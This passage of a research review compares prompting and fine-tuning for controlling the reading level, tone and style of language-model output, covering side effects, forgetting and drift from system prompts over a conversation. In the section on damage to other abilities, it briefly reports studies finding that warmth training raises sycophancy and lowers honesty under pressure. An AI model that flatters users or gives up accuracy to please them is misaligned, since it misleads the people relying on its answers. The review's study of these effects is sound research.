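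The DPO version of Qwen2.5 and the CEFR-trained model had similar success rates when their replies were about equally difficult. The DPO version succeeded 95.3 per cent of the time at its second-easiest setting, and the CEFR-trained model 95.7 per cent at A1. At its easiest setting, the DPO version succeeded 87.2 per cent of the time, but its replies there were far easier than A1 replies.

The smaller spread is less clearly an advantage of fine-tuning over prompting. Eleven numbers, including the word count and the depth of the grammar, specify a reply much more closely than a request for B1, which a short or a long reply could satisfy. Some of the improvement may therefore come from telling the model more. Separating the two effects would require giving the same numbers to a model without special training, which Xu and colleagues didn't do with Qwen-plus or the untrained small models. Qwen-plus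 would probably have done badly, given how poorly other chat models follow numerical targets for formality and word length, but this is a guess.

The test also suited the models trained with numbers, because Dilaprix averages the same eleven features that their prompts specified, while the CEFR-trained models had a different target. This advantage is less of a concern because Dilaprix agrees closely with expert judgments of difficulty. However, the experts judged a sample of utterances from textbook dialogues, and the index could be less accurate for a model trained to produce its features on demand.

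The effect of DPO is also hard to compare, because only the models trained with numbers received it. Xu and colleagues measure its benefit by the area under the curve of success rate against difficulty. For Qwen2.5, this area grew from 0.703 to 0.786 with DPO. About four-fifths of the growth comes from a wider control range and the rest from a higher success rate.

In a further experiment, they trained Qwen2.5 with numbers eleven more times, leaving out one feature each time. Leaving out the share of elementary words narrowed the control range the most, from 0.741 to 0.676. If a model stopped varying one of the eleven features and the index still counted it, the range should shrink by about an eleventh, or 0.067. The actual loss was 0.065, which suggests that nothing else in the prompt made the model choose elementary words. Most of the other features mattered less, probably because they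 overlap. For example, a target for a fourth readability formula adds little when the model already has targets for three.

The word count was the one feature whose removal helped, and the model also followed it more accurately than any other.

All of these results are for single replies, so they give no evidence about drift over a conversation.

### The same model, prompted and fine-tuned

*Grammar Control in Dialogue Response Generation for Language Learning Chatbots* (Glandorf, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tests control of grammar in the same model with and without fine-tuning, which avoids the largest flaw in the comparison with Qwen-plus. A teacher might want a chatbot to use a construction such as "would not have" with a past participle, so that learners see it in a conversation and try it themselves.

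Glandorf and colleagues trained detectors for 53 constructions involving superlatives, negation and the word "would". They kept the 28 detectors whose detections were correct at least 80 per cent of the time. They then gave Llama 3 8B four turns of a conversation and asked it to reply using one to six of these constructions. GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 to 5.

| Method, all with Llama 3 8B | Requested constructions used | Appropriateness | Grammatical correctness |
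|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 43.2% | 4.45 | 4.92 |
| Fine-tuning | 51.5% | 4.09 | 4.70 |
| Guided decoding | 59.3% | 4.31 | 4.87 |
| Fine-tuning and guided decoding | 63.7% | 3.45 | 4.13 |

Fine-tuning improved control by about eight percentage points but made the replies worse. Guided decoding, which uses small classifiers to adjust token probabilities, gave better control and better replies than fine-tuning. Combining the two methods gave the best control but sharply reduced the quality of the replies. Prompted GPT-3.5 used only 38.6 per cent of the constructions, although its replies scored highest for appropriateness, at 4.76.

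The loss of quality may be due to the training data. Glandorf and colleagues used their detectors to find replies with the right constructions in existing collections of conversations, and the model learned to write like the speakers in those collections. With better replies to learn from, fine-tuning might not have hurt quality as much.

The benefit of fine-tuning also depended on the form of the request. In a second task, the request named a category of grammar at a CEFR level, such as superlatives at A2, instead of describing a construction. The fine-tuned model was then only slightly better than the prompted one. Fine-tuning a model on one form of request may therefore not give the same control with another.

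Some constructions were hard for every method. No model used "would" in reported speech more than 7.9 per cent of the time when asked to. The researchers paired constructions with conversations at random, rather than waiting for a suitable moment as a human teacher would, so reported speech may not have fitted most of the conversations.

### One hundred examples of a conversational tone

Marquardt and Brule found a far larger benefit in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025), where they trained models to answer questions in a tone suited to a voice assistant. They counted an answer as conversational if it scored at least 60 for Flesch reading ease, on which easier text scores higher.

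The models that were not fine-tuned got a system prompt that asked for a natural spoken tone, one to four sentences and a reading ease above 60. The fine-tuned models got a shorter prompt that mentioned only the tone.

| Model | Prompted | Fine-tuned on 100 examples | Fine-tuned on 9,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 29.4% | 90.8% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 45.6% | 90.1% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.1% | 23.2% to 95.1%, depending on settings | 97.4% |

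One question was about the advantage of a CI/CD pipeline, which is software that automatically tests and releases code. GPT-4o mini's prompted answer included the phrase "integrating code changes and deploying them" and scored 34. Its answer after fine-tuning, that the pipeline "just automates the boring stuff", scored 75.

The comparison was unfair to prompting in one important way. Marquardt and Brule fine-tuned models only on answers that scored at least 75, so those models learned to aim well above the pass mark of 60, while the prompted models were told the pass mark itself. A prompted model whose scores scattered evenly around 60 would be following the prompt quite well but would still fail half the time. Marquardt and Brule could easily have asked for a score of 80 or added a few examples to the prompt. These changes might not have closed the gap, because the prompted answers printed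 in the paper scored only 34 to 43.

The pass mark also has no upper limit, so an answer that scored 100 would count as a success. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning can move a model's style a long way in one direction, but not that it can hold the style at a chosen level.

Marquardt and Brule write that most configurations passed 90 per cent with 100 examples, but in their detailed figures for Llama 3.2 1B, only 3 of 18 did. All three used the highest learning rate and the same numerical precision, so a developer with 100 examples may need to try many settings. Restack sponsored the research and sells software for deploying custom models, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

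Sahler and Jentzsch got the opposite result with almost the same number of examples. In *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts* (2025), they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer 80 questions in each of six emotions. One request was to name the capital of France while expressing disgust. They then used a classifier to predict the emotion of each answer and calculated an overall accuracy score between 0 and 1.

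The best prompt, with six examples written by a person, scored 0.785. The same model fine-tuned on 96 examples scored 0.743, almost the same as the best prompt without examples (0.739). The fine-tuned model also repeated itself more and answered 90 per cent of the factual questions correctly, compared with 97.5 per cent for the best prompt.

Sahler and Jentzsch chose the best prompt by its score on the same questions they used for the comparison. A different person's prompt with the same number of examples scored only 0.645, so an average developer's few-shot prompt might do worse than fine-tuning.

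The kind of target probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Chat models tend to follow a familiar word, such as the name of an emotion, better than a number. The data also differed, since six people wrote the emotional examples in their own ways, while software checked every conversational answer with the formula used in the test.

### Giving both models the same number

Giving the same numerical targets to trained and untrained models would settle the question about Qwen-plus. Hubarava and Gao (2026) ran a close equivalent of this experiment in text simplification. In *Taming CATS*, they asked Llama models to rewrite texts at a given Flesch–Kincaid grade or a given fraction of the original length, using the same prompt and targets before and after fine-tuning. The table shows how far the smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, missed the target on average.

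| Type of text | Grade, before | Grade, after | Length ratio, before | Length ratio, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 3.45 | 3.96 | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| Public administration | 2.92 | 2.56 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Encyclopedia | 3.66 | 4.25 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| News | 2.89 | 2.51 | 0.35 | 0.72 |

Fine-tuning brought Llama 3.1 8B closer to the target grade for two types of text and further away for the other two. These figures don't support Hubarava and Gao's description of the improvement in error as consistent. The gap from the target fell from 6.46 grades to 2.18 on public administration texts and rose slightly on encyclopedia texts. It appears to have nearly tripled on news, but the published scores for the model before fine-tuning are identical for news and encyclopedia texts on all three measures, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

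The length figures overstate how well the models followed the targets. In every collection except the news articles, the simplified texts were about as long as the originals, so a model could get close to most targets by learning to keep the length unchanged. In the news collection, where lengths varied more, the small model's miss doubled, but the 8B model's fell from 0.56 to 0.36.

The weak results on grade may be partly because most of the texts were single sentences, where a small edit can change a readability score a lot. In one medical example, the target was 15.2 on the Automated Readability Index and the original sentence scored 20.1. The fine-tuned 1B model changed a couple of words and replaced a semicolon with a full stop, and the score dropped to 11.8. It would be hard for any model to learn a smooth relation between the score and the text from examples like this.

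Hubarava and Gao couldn't make the same comparison for the Qwen and Mistral models they tested because, without fine-tuning, these models often responded to the prompt with empty or repetitive text. A simpler prompt might have worked, but then the prompt would have changed along with the training. Keeping the prompt the same is the right way to find out what training adds. But a developer choosing between the methods would write the best prompt for each, and a comparison that gives a model without fine-tuning a format designed for fine-tuning will make prompting look worse than it is.

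### Which prompted model to compare with

Some claims for small fine-tuned models rest on comparisons with weak baselines. In *Children's English Reading Story Generation via Supervised Fine-Tuning of Compact LLMs*, Shen, Gilda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three 8-billion-parameter models to write stories for 129 phonics lessons. The fine-tuned models' stories were mostly easier to read than GPT-4o's and about as easy as Llama 3.3 70B's. But the two larger models, both from 2024, wrote their stories from a prompt without examples, and the small models were trained on those same stories.

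In two of their four training versions, Shen and colleagues also selected or gave more weight to stories that scored well on measures they later used in the test, including readability. A developer could select from GPT-4o's stories in much the same way without training anything. The new stories were easier, but Shen and colleagues say they were still too hard on average for children below second-grade level.

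The fine-tuned model in a comparison can also be weak. In *Analysing Zero-Shot Readability-Controlled Sentence Simplification* (2024), GPT-4 with its best prompt had a root-mean-square error of 1.66 CEFR levels from the target. The error was 2.08 for a model trained for the task and would have been 2.45 for copying the original sentence. The levels of the trained model's sentences barely correlated with the targets, so the result shows only that GPT-4 did better than a model that had failed to learn the task.

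*Findings of the TSAR 2025 Shared Task on Readability-Controlled Text Simplification* (Alva-Manchego, Stodden et al., 2025) describes a competition to rewrite B2 and C1 texts at A2 or B1, in which teams could choose their own method. Twenty teams entered 48 systems. Prompting was the main strategy in 28 of the systems and fine-tuning in 4. The winning team gave four kinds of prompt to six models, including GPT-5, and chose the best draft by its scored level and its closeness in meaning to the original.

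One team in the competition tried both methods with the same procedure, in which the model rewrote a text until it reached the target level, up to five times. The team's fine-tuned Llama did worse than its prompted models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 8B. The competition is good evidence that prompting works well when a developer can generate many drafts. It is weaker evidence against fine-tuning, which few teams tried and which may take too long for a competition.

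The top scores also warrant some scepticism. On the competition's automatic scorer, some systems had almost no error, while the English teachers who wrote the reference versions missed their own targets by about 0.6 levels. The systems probably scored better because selecting among many drafts had fitted their texts to the scorer's criteria for A2, not because they were better than experienced teachers at judging what an A2 learner can read. Alva-Manchego and colleagues themselves warn that systems are starting to reach the limits of the existing measures.

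Even with newer models, whether a fine-tuned small model comes out ahead depends on which model it is compared with. *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) compares models at detecting anxiety in social media posts. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B scored 0.812, slightly above GPT-5.6 Luna's 0.806 and below Claude Sonnet 5's 0.846. Classifying posts is a different task from writing at a chosen level, but the same caution applies to CaLM. It matched one prompt for GPT-4 in 2024, which is a poor guide to how it would compare with a current model.

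## Unwanted changes and loss of quality

A model can bring a text to its target level but make it stiffer, leave something out or get a fact wrong. Some loss of quality is unavoidable, since a beginner's vocabulary can't express everything, but a lot of it comes from the method used to control the level.

### Rewriting with four attributes

Chang and colleagues tested models for unrequested changes by having them rewrite 64 texts from news articles, novels, Reddit posts and television episode recaps, with 32 different requests for each text. Every request named three of four attributes (reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length), and the model had to leave the fourth unchanged. A typical prompt asked for a longer, more formal version with less varied vocabulary.

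Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family. But the larger models still changed much that they should have left alone. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median orthogonality, at 0.718, so a typical rewrite moved in a direction about 46 degrees away from the requested one. Its median steering error, the distance between the target and the result, was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing levels at random. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models showed the same pattern, though all date from 2025 or earlier.

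Chang and colleagues attribute the high orthogonality to side effects. This is only partly right, because a model can score badly without changing any attribute the user wanted left alone. Suppose a user wants difficulty and formality to rise by 0.4 each, and the model raises difficulty by 0.4 but formality by only 0.1. Even if nothing else changes, the orthogonality is 0.51, because the two requested changes are in the wrong proportion.

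### Harder text comes out more formal

When Llama 3.3 70B made texts harder to read in response to requests that mentioned difficulty but not formality, it usually made them more formal as well.

In ordinary writing the two go together, but the scores don't have to. Chang and colleagues measure formality from the percentages of different parts of speech:

$$F = \frac{100 + (\text{nouns} + \text{adjectives} + \text{prepositions} + \text{articles}) - (\text{pronouns} + \text{verbs} + \text{adverbs} + \text{interjections})}{2}$$

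"She saw it" has two pronouns and a verb, so its formality is 0. "The man saw the dog" scores 80, although its Flesch–Kincaid grade is less than one grade higher. A writer can therefore make a text much more "formal" in this sense while keeping it easy. (Neither sentence is formal in the everyday sense, which is a weakness of the measure.)

Harder text is usually more formal, and Llama 3.3 70B did worse on requests that went against this correlation. Its median steering error was 0.535 when it was told to change difficulty and formality in opposite directions, such as making text harder but less formal, and 0.404 when it was told to raise both or lower both. This matters because a government letter to people new to a language should be both easy and formal.

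Models may have learned the correlation from their training text, but Chang and colleagues suspect that this is not the only cause. Several pairs of attributes rose and fell together in their source texts. However, many of the correlations had the opposite sign in the part of Llama 3.1 8B's changes that neither the source text nor the request explained. This was a small analysis of one model, so the cause remains uncertain.

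### Better prompts, more drafts or training

Chang and colleagues then tried to reduce the errors of Llama 3.1 8B. In their usual prompt, they told the model that it "MUST not change anything else". When they dropped this instruction and added concrete suggestions, such as using fewer contractions, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444. The instruction may have discouraged requested changes as well as unrequested ones. None of the prompts they tried came close to removing the side effects.

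Best-of-N sampling worked better. With four drafts per request, the small model's median steering error was 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with a single draft. So the small model could produce good rewrites but rarely did. Further drafts helped less and less, and each doubling lowered the median error by at most 0.031. Generating 128 drafts per request took up to 8 GPU-hours, while a single draft took about half an hour.

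The reinforcement learning experiment used a simplified task with two attributes, difficulty and formality, and each request named only one of them. The training set had 384 texts with 8 requests each. The model wrote 64 versions for every request, and the training used the eight closest to the target and the eight furthest from it. The table gives averages over 1,024 requests about new texts.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
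|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one draft | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Untrained, best of 128 drafts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the full steering error cut the average error by 60 per cent, and a single draft from the trained model beat the untrained model's best of 128. The training took six GPU-days, about as much computing as 18 test runs with 128 drafts, so a service with many users would soon save that much computing.

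Orthogonality went up slightly after training, from 0.147 to 0.160. (The paper's main text gives the trained figure as 0.121, but in its table that number belongs to best-of-128.) The untrained model's low figure is misleading because the model returned 135 of the 1,024 texts word for word, and a copy has no side effects but also makes none of the requested changes. The untrained model's average miscalibration was 0.986, almost the same as the score of 1 it would have got by copying every text.

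After training, the model stopped copying. BLEU, which measures overlapping wording and is 1 for identical texts, fell from 0.864 to 0.529. The trained model therefore made much larger changes, and about the same share of them went in the wrong direction. The side effects probably grew in absolute terms, but the user got far more of what they had asked for.

The last two rows of the table show why the reward has to cover both kinds of error. If a request concerns difficulty and the reward covers only miscalibration, every level of formality gets the same reward, so nothing in training keeps formality in place. A reward for orthogonality alone does not depend on how far the difficulty moves or in which direction. The model trained on it ended up further from the requested level than if it had copied the text. Chang and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture, but it fits the numbers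 well.

### What the trained model learned

The model was trained only on requests to change one attribute, but Chang and colleagues also tested it on requests to change both. Before training, average orthogonality (lower is better) was 0.216 when the two changes went in the same direction and 0.330 when they went in opposite directions. After training, it was 0.322 and 0.317. The researchers take the smaller gap as a sign that the model had learned to control the attributes independently. However, the gap shrank mainly because results for same-direction requests got worse, so it is weak evidence of better control.

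One of their examples does show independent control. The task was to make a Reddit post more formal but easier to read. The untrained model turned "i know x from high school" into a sentence about "The individual in question, who shall be referred to as X". Its rewrite raised the average syllables per word from 1.1 to 1.7, which added about seven grades to the difficulty. The trained model also used longer words, averaging 1.4 syllables, but it cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, which slightly more than offsets the longer words in the Flesch–Kincaid formula. Chang and colleagues picked this example because it showed the largest reduction in unwanted movement.

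In a less encouraging example, the trained model was asked to make a news story about a singer much more informal, and it wrote that she was "just totally getting roasted on Twitter right now". Interjections rose from 0.1 to 7.4 per cent of the words, and the formality score fell by 17 points. The filler made the sentences longer, so the reading grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6, which counts as a side effect. Few readers would find the new version nearly three grades harder, but readers would probably find it irritating, which none of the four scores measures.

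### When the message doesn't fit the level

Some messages are too complicated for very short, simple sentences. For example, a beginner's version of "The landlord will return the deposit unless the tenant leaves early" might be "You pay some money first. You get it back later. But you must stay to the end." This version is six words longer and leaves out who has the money. If the writer also has a limit of ten words, they have to cut even more of the message.

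Nobody can measure exactly how much loss is unavoidable at a target level, because that would require knowing the best possible text at that level. But comparing two methods at the same level can show a minimum for the avoidable loss. If one method fails 20 per cent of the time and another produces equally easy text but fails 5 per cent of the time, at least 15 percentage points of the first method's failures were avoidable.

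In the tutoring experiment by Xu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned with numerical targets gave a successful reply 80.6 per cent of the time at the easiest setting. After preference training, its success rate was 86.3 per cent, even though its replies were slightly easier. At least 5.7 percentage points of the original loss were therefore due to the original training method.

Prompted Qwen-plus succeeded only 79 per cent of the time at C2, while Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned on Qwen-plus's replies, succeeded 95.4 per cent of the time at almost the same measured difficulty. Most of the prompted model's failures at C2 were therefore avoidable too. A tutor can use sophisticated language and still ask whether Anna can ride a bike.

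Xu and colleagues suggest that the remaining failures at the easy end come from tasks that need long replies, such as the one about drawing mountains and asking Tom about the park. But a tutor could say "I like drawing mountains. They are beautiful. Do you like drawing at the park, Tom?" This reply does nearly everything the task requires and has a Flesch–Kincaid grade of 2.1. Its length of 15 words is more likely to be the problem, since the easiest setting asks for a reply shorter than about 95 per cent of the textbook replies.

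This would also explain why the tutor did slightly better when Xu and colleagues left length out of its targets. A developer who wants easy language should probably let the length vary, unless they have another reason to limit it.

### Content lost to an instruction

A prompt about style can make a model leave out content even when the style doesn't require leaving it out. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave seven chat models 40 questions with added restrictions, such as a ban on commas. Language models then compared each restricted answer with the same model's ordinary answer. Ratings for comprehensiveness fell by 14 to 48 per cent, depending on the model, and ten human raters found similar losses in the three models they checked. In a smaller sample, the restricted answers kept half of the factual claims.

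Most of the length that models lost when they had to avoid commas or the word "the" was avoidable. Llama 3.1 8B kept only 49 per cent of the original length when it had to follow the restriction from the start, but 96 per cent when it first answered freely and then rewrote its answer to comply. Rewriting also raised the figure from 52 to 91 per cent for Mistral 7B and from 13 to 59 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B. The comparison favours rewriting a little, because the rewriting prompt also told the model to stay comprehensive.

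An instruction to use plain language, which is closer to asking for a target level, reduced comprehensiveness by 33 per cent for Llama and 50 per cent for Qwen. Some of that loss is desirable, since a beginner may be better off with less detail. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues didn't test whether writing freely first and then simplifying would recover the rest. A developer could easily test this, but rewriting can also lose meaning. When Zhang, Qiu and colleagues had models simplify sentences one level at a time, the results lost more meaning than when the models did it in a single step.

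Good marks for texts rated on their own are weak evidence that a method has left nothing out. When a language model graded Llama's answers one at a time, the restrictions seemed to lower quality by only 3.5 per cent. When it compared the restricted and ordinary answers side by side, the drop in comprehensiveness was 23.4 per cent.

Prompts can also change how an answer comes across. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026), answers from models told to be concise were judged more expert in only 25.6 per cent of comparisons.

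Long prompts also use extra tokens throughout a conversation. Over twenty turns, Malik and colleagues' longest prompt would use about 42,000 more tokens than the short one for their fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning doesn't always remove the need for a long prompt. Xu and colleagues' trained tutor still needs one that defines eleven linguistic features and gives a target value for each.

### Damage to other abilities

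Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for everything, so training for one style can damage unrelated abilities. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026) reports that training five models to write more warmly raised their error rates on consequential tasks by 10 to 30 percentage points.

The tone may not have caused all of this. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, trained three small models on 15,870 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, with either the original replies or versions rewritten to sound warm. They also trained models on 4,803 warm answers to tasks like those in their tests. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics problems.

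| Model | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies | Warm answers to similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 25% | 41% | 38% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83% | 84% | 80% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1, small version | 82% | 55% | 59% | 82% |

Two of the models lost a lot of accuracy even when trained on the original replies, whose tone had not been changed. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem was the mismatch between the training conversations and the tests. Their conclusion is convincing for mathematics, and it means any study of style training needs a comparison model trained on the same data without the style.

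However, uniform warmth probably did some harm in their experiments. On a test of whether models stay honest under pressure, the models trained on warm answers to similar tasks scored 27, 22 and 55 per cent. Models trained on the same requests, but with a tone chosen to suit each kind of task, scored 42, 51 and 62 per cent. Only the answers differed between the two sets of training data.

Asking for warmth in a prompt also reduced accuracy in some tests, although a developer can delete a prompt that does this. GPT-4o mini's accuracy in mathematics fell from 91.5 to 84.6 per cent as the prompts asked for more warmth. A prompt that asked for warmth only in response to emotional messages kept accuracy within about one point of the original. A warm prompt raised Llama's accuracy in mathematics from 39 to 65 per cent but halved its accuracy in medical reasoning.

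Sometimes a change that the developer wanted causes the damage. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) fine-tuned a model on 519 short, plain answers without lists. The median answer shrank from about 1,480 characters to 152. Warnings about investment risk also became about 22 percentage points less common, although the training examples contained nothing about them.

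Han then assigned the original and fine-tuned models the same answer lengths. The gap shrank to 3 to 5 points for longer answers and disappeared for answers of 200 characters or fewer, so the warnings were lost mostly because the answers were short. Further training on answers that contained the warnings brought them back, even though the answers were still much shorter than the original model's. Han cautions that the logs for this part of the study can't confirm which version of the model produced which answers.

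Training can also make a model's output more repetitive, which would be a nuisance in a tutor that learners use every day. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, found that training on preferences, including by reinforcement learning, could reduce variety by the usual measures. However, it produced so many more good outputs that the number of good, distinct ones went up. This gain may not carry over to training for a target level, because the models they studied had learned from judgments of overall quality, and a reward for difficulty alone does not favor better writing.

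### How much forgetting is avoidable?

Estimates of how much a model forgets during fine-tuning vary widely. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning lowered scores for general abilities by 33.2 percentage points on average. These abilities included following instructions, which also declined and which a tutor needs to stay on topic. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) reports no loss on four benchmarks after fine-tuning on poetry, medical text or Welsh. None of these experiments trained a model to write at a target reading level, so the likely damage to a tutor trained that way is uncertain.

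Much of the variation may come from the training settings. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B to use software tools. They compared different learning rates (how far each update moves the weights) and batch sizes (the number of examples per update). Lowering both reduced performance on the new task by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points of performance on earlier abilities. A developer who looked only at the new task would have picked the settings that did more damage to those earlier abilities.

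Researchers who study level control usually choose their settings by how well the model hits the target, so they could easily overlook harm to its other abilities. The risk is probably greatest with small datasets. When Marquardt and Brule trained Llama 3.2 1B on 100 examples of a conversational tone, only runs at the highest learning rate they tried passed 90 per cent. Those runs might have taught the model the tone at the expense of other abilities, and a readability score wouldn't have shown this.

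## How prompted control drifts during a conversation

A tutor model may start at the right level and then drift from it. In simulated Spanish lessons, chat models told to write for beginners wrote harder text as the lesson went on, and the gap between their beginner and advanced text shrank. The drift has several plausible causes, and it is still unclear whether it eventually stops.

### Nine turns of Spanish

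Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025), in *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*, tested four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. In each dialogue, one model played both tutor and student, with a separate chat history for each role. The tutor's system prompt named a level (A1, B1 or C1), told the model to keep its grammar and vocabulary to that level, and included the official summary of what a learner at that level can do. The student always opened with "Hola". Each model produced 30 nine-turn dialogues at each level, 360 in all across the four models.

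The tutor's messages were scored with three Spanish readability formulas and measured for length and grammatical structure. One of the formulas, Fernández Huerta, is a Spanish version of Flesch reading ease, so a higher score means easier text. Depending on the model, B1 messages averaged 4 to 9 points lower than A1 messages, and C1 messages averaged 12 to 17 points lower than A1. The prompts therefore put the levels in the right order. But even the lowest averages were around 70, which is suitable for schoolchildren on the formula's usual scale, so the C1 tutor's messages were probably too easy.

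As the dialogues went on, the messages became longer and harder to read at all three levels, and the levels converged on both measures. Gemma was a partial exception, because its B1 messages suddenly became easier to read near the end. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan call the convergence "alignment drift" and interpret it as a return to the models' unconstrained behaviour. However, they didn't test a tutor without a level in its prompt, so they had no unconstrained behaviour to compare with.

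Some of the rise in difficulty would occur even with perfect control, because a reply to "Hola" is a greeting and later replies have more to cover. But greetings are simple at every level, so this effect should make the levels start close together and then separate, and it can't easily explain why they converged.

The study's statistical tests don't cover the convergence. For each model and measure, the researchers fitted

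$$\text{score}_{ij} = \beta_{\text{level}(j)} + u_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where *i* is a message, *j* is a dialogue, β is the average for the dialogue's level, *u* allows some dialogues to be easier than others, and ε is noise. The turn number doesn't appear in the formula. A significant result therefore means that the levels differed on average over whole dialogues, which could be true whether the gap was shrinking, growing or constant. To test for drift, the researchers could have added an effect of the turn number and let it differ between levels. The evidence for convergence comes from their graphs instead. The graphs show it for all four models, so it is probably real, but its size and speed are uncertain.

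The simulated student is a bigger problem. Its prompt described it as a student learning Spanish but gave it no level, so the A1 tutor may have spent nine turns talking to a fluent speaker. If a tutor picks up its partner's style, all three tutors would have moved towards the same student's style, and their levels would have converged even if the instruction's effect hadn't weakened. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan acknowledge that they didn't examine the student. They expect similar results with people, because models also stray from system prompts in conversations with real users. But a real beginner writes short, simple sentences, which might help to keep the tutor at A1.

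### A shrinking share of the context

The best-known explanation of drift is that the system prompt becomes a smaller and more distant part of the context. A language model computes each new token from weighted combinations of the tokens before it, and the weights, called attention, add up to 1. If every token had the same weight, a prompt of *P* tokens followed by *t* tokens of conversation would get *P*/(*P* + *t*) of the attention. A 200-token prompt would get half after 200 tokens of conversation and a tenth after 1,800.

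*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements of both the drift and the model's attention to the system prompt. The researchers wrote 100 system prompts, such as "Always reply in French", each with a program to check whether a reply complied. Two copies of Llama 2 70B with different prompts then talked to each other for eight rounds. At each round, the researchers replaced the partner's message with a test question and checked the answer. Compliance gradually fell, averaged over 200 conversations.

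Li and colleagues tracked the system prompt's share of attention in the smaller Llama 2 7B. It stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. If the model gave every token equal weight, the share would have fallen smoothly throughout each reply, so the simplest version of the explanation doesn't fit. Li and colleagues suggest that the model's own words stay close to the prompt in its internal representation, while the user's words add new directions that compete with it. They prove a version of this for a simplified model. But their published graph covers only one of about a thousand attention heads, in a different model from the one whose drift they measured. They also say that it shows only that drift and falling attention occur together.

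They also tried raising the prompt's share of attention directly with a method called split-softmax, which replaces a share π with π*ᵏ*, where *k* is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights to match. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 4 per cent becomes 20 per cent. The model followed its system prompt better, but its accuracy on exam questions fell as the boost grew. This supports the attention account only moderately, since extra attention to an instruction might improve compliance whatever had caused it to fall. Repeating the system prompt worked better than split-softmax in later turns, when lost attention should do the most harm.

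Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, ran a more controlled test on small models. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, each followed by the same human-written text, and compared the model's internal states along that text, so any difference came from the prompts. In the deeper layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to *t*^(−α), where *t* is the length of the text and α was between about 0.55 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, when the text is ten times as long, about a quarter of the difference remains.

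Xiang then raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens by enough to offset what they would lose under equal weighting. In the last layer of a model with 160 million weights, α fell from 0.65 to 0.25. An equally strong boost to a stretch of later text lowered it only to 0.53. This is much better evidence that dilution makes a prompt's influence fade, at least in small models without chat training. Boosting the prompt also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 16 per cent.

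Attention weights are a poor guide to the prompt's influence. Trained models put a lot of weight on tokens, such as the first one, that carry no information about the particular prompt. Li and colleagues' graph of attention is therefore weak evidence of how much influence their system prompts had lost.

In a test closer to tutoring, Xiang told Qwen2.5 1.5B to answer only in French and had it write a story over eight turns while the user wrote in English. The French share of its replies fell from 0.90 in the first turn to between 0.81 and 0.87 later. With a boost that grew as the conversation got longer, the share over the last three turns was 0.90 or 0.96, depending on the boost's strength. A constant boost gave 0.94 at both strengths. The growing boost therefore had no clear advantage, though it should have had one if growing dilution were the main problem. But each condition had only 32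 conversations, and Xiang describes the differences as trends rather than significant effects.

### Copying earlier replies

A tutor's replies also become part of its context. If a reply meant to be at A1 contains a B1 sentence, the model may imitate it in the next reply, and the one after that then has two B1 examples to follow. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) proposes a similar feedback loop, in which a system bases new inferences about a user on its earlier ones, so its replies depend less on the user's latest message. The paper is conceptual and contains no measurements.

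Xiang found that when small models wrote freely for 512 tokens, a simple classifier that saw only a short stretch of the output could identify which of two languages the prompt was written in. It was right 81 to 84 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The prompt's direct influence had faded, but each new word followed text that was already in the right language. A tutor's level might persist in the same way, with easy replies leading to more easy replies until a hard one starts to make later replies harder.

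However, the same classifier could no longer identify the prompt's genre. Reading difficulty is more like genre than like language, since a model can much more easily write a slightly harder sentence by accident than a sentence in Chinese. So a reading level may be less self-sustaining than French.

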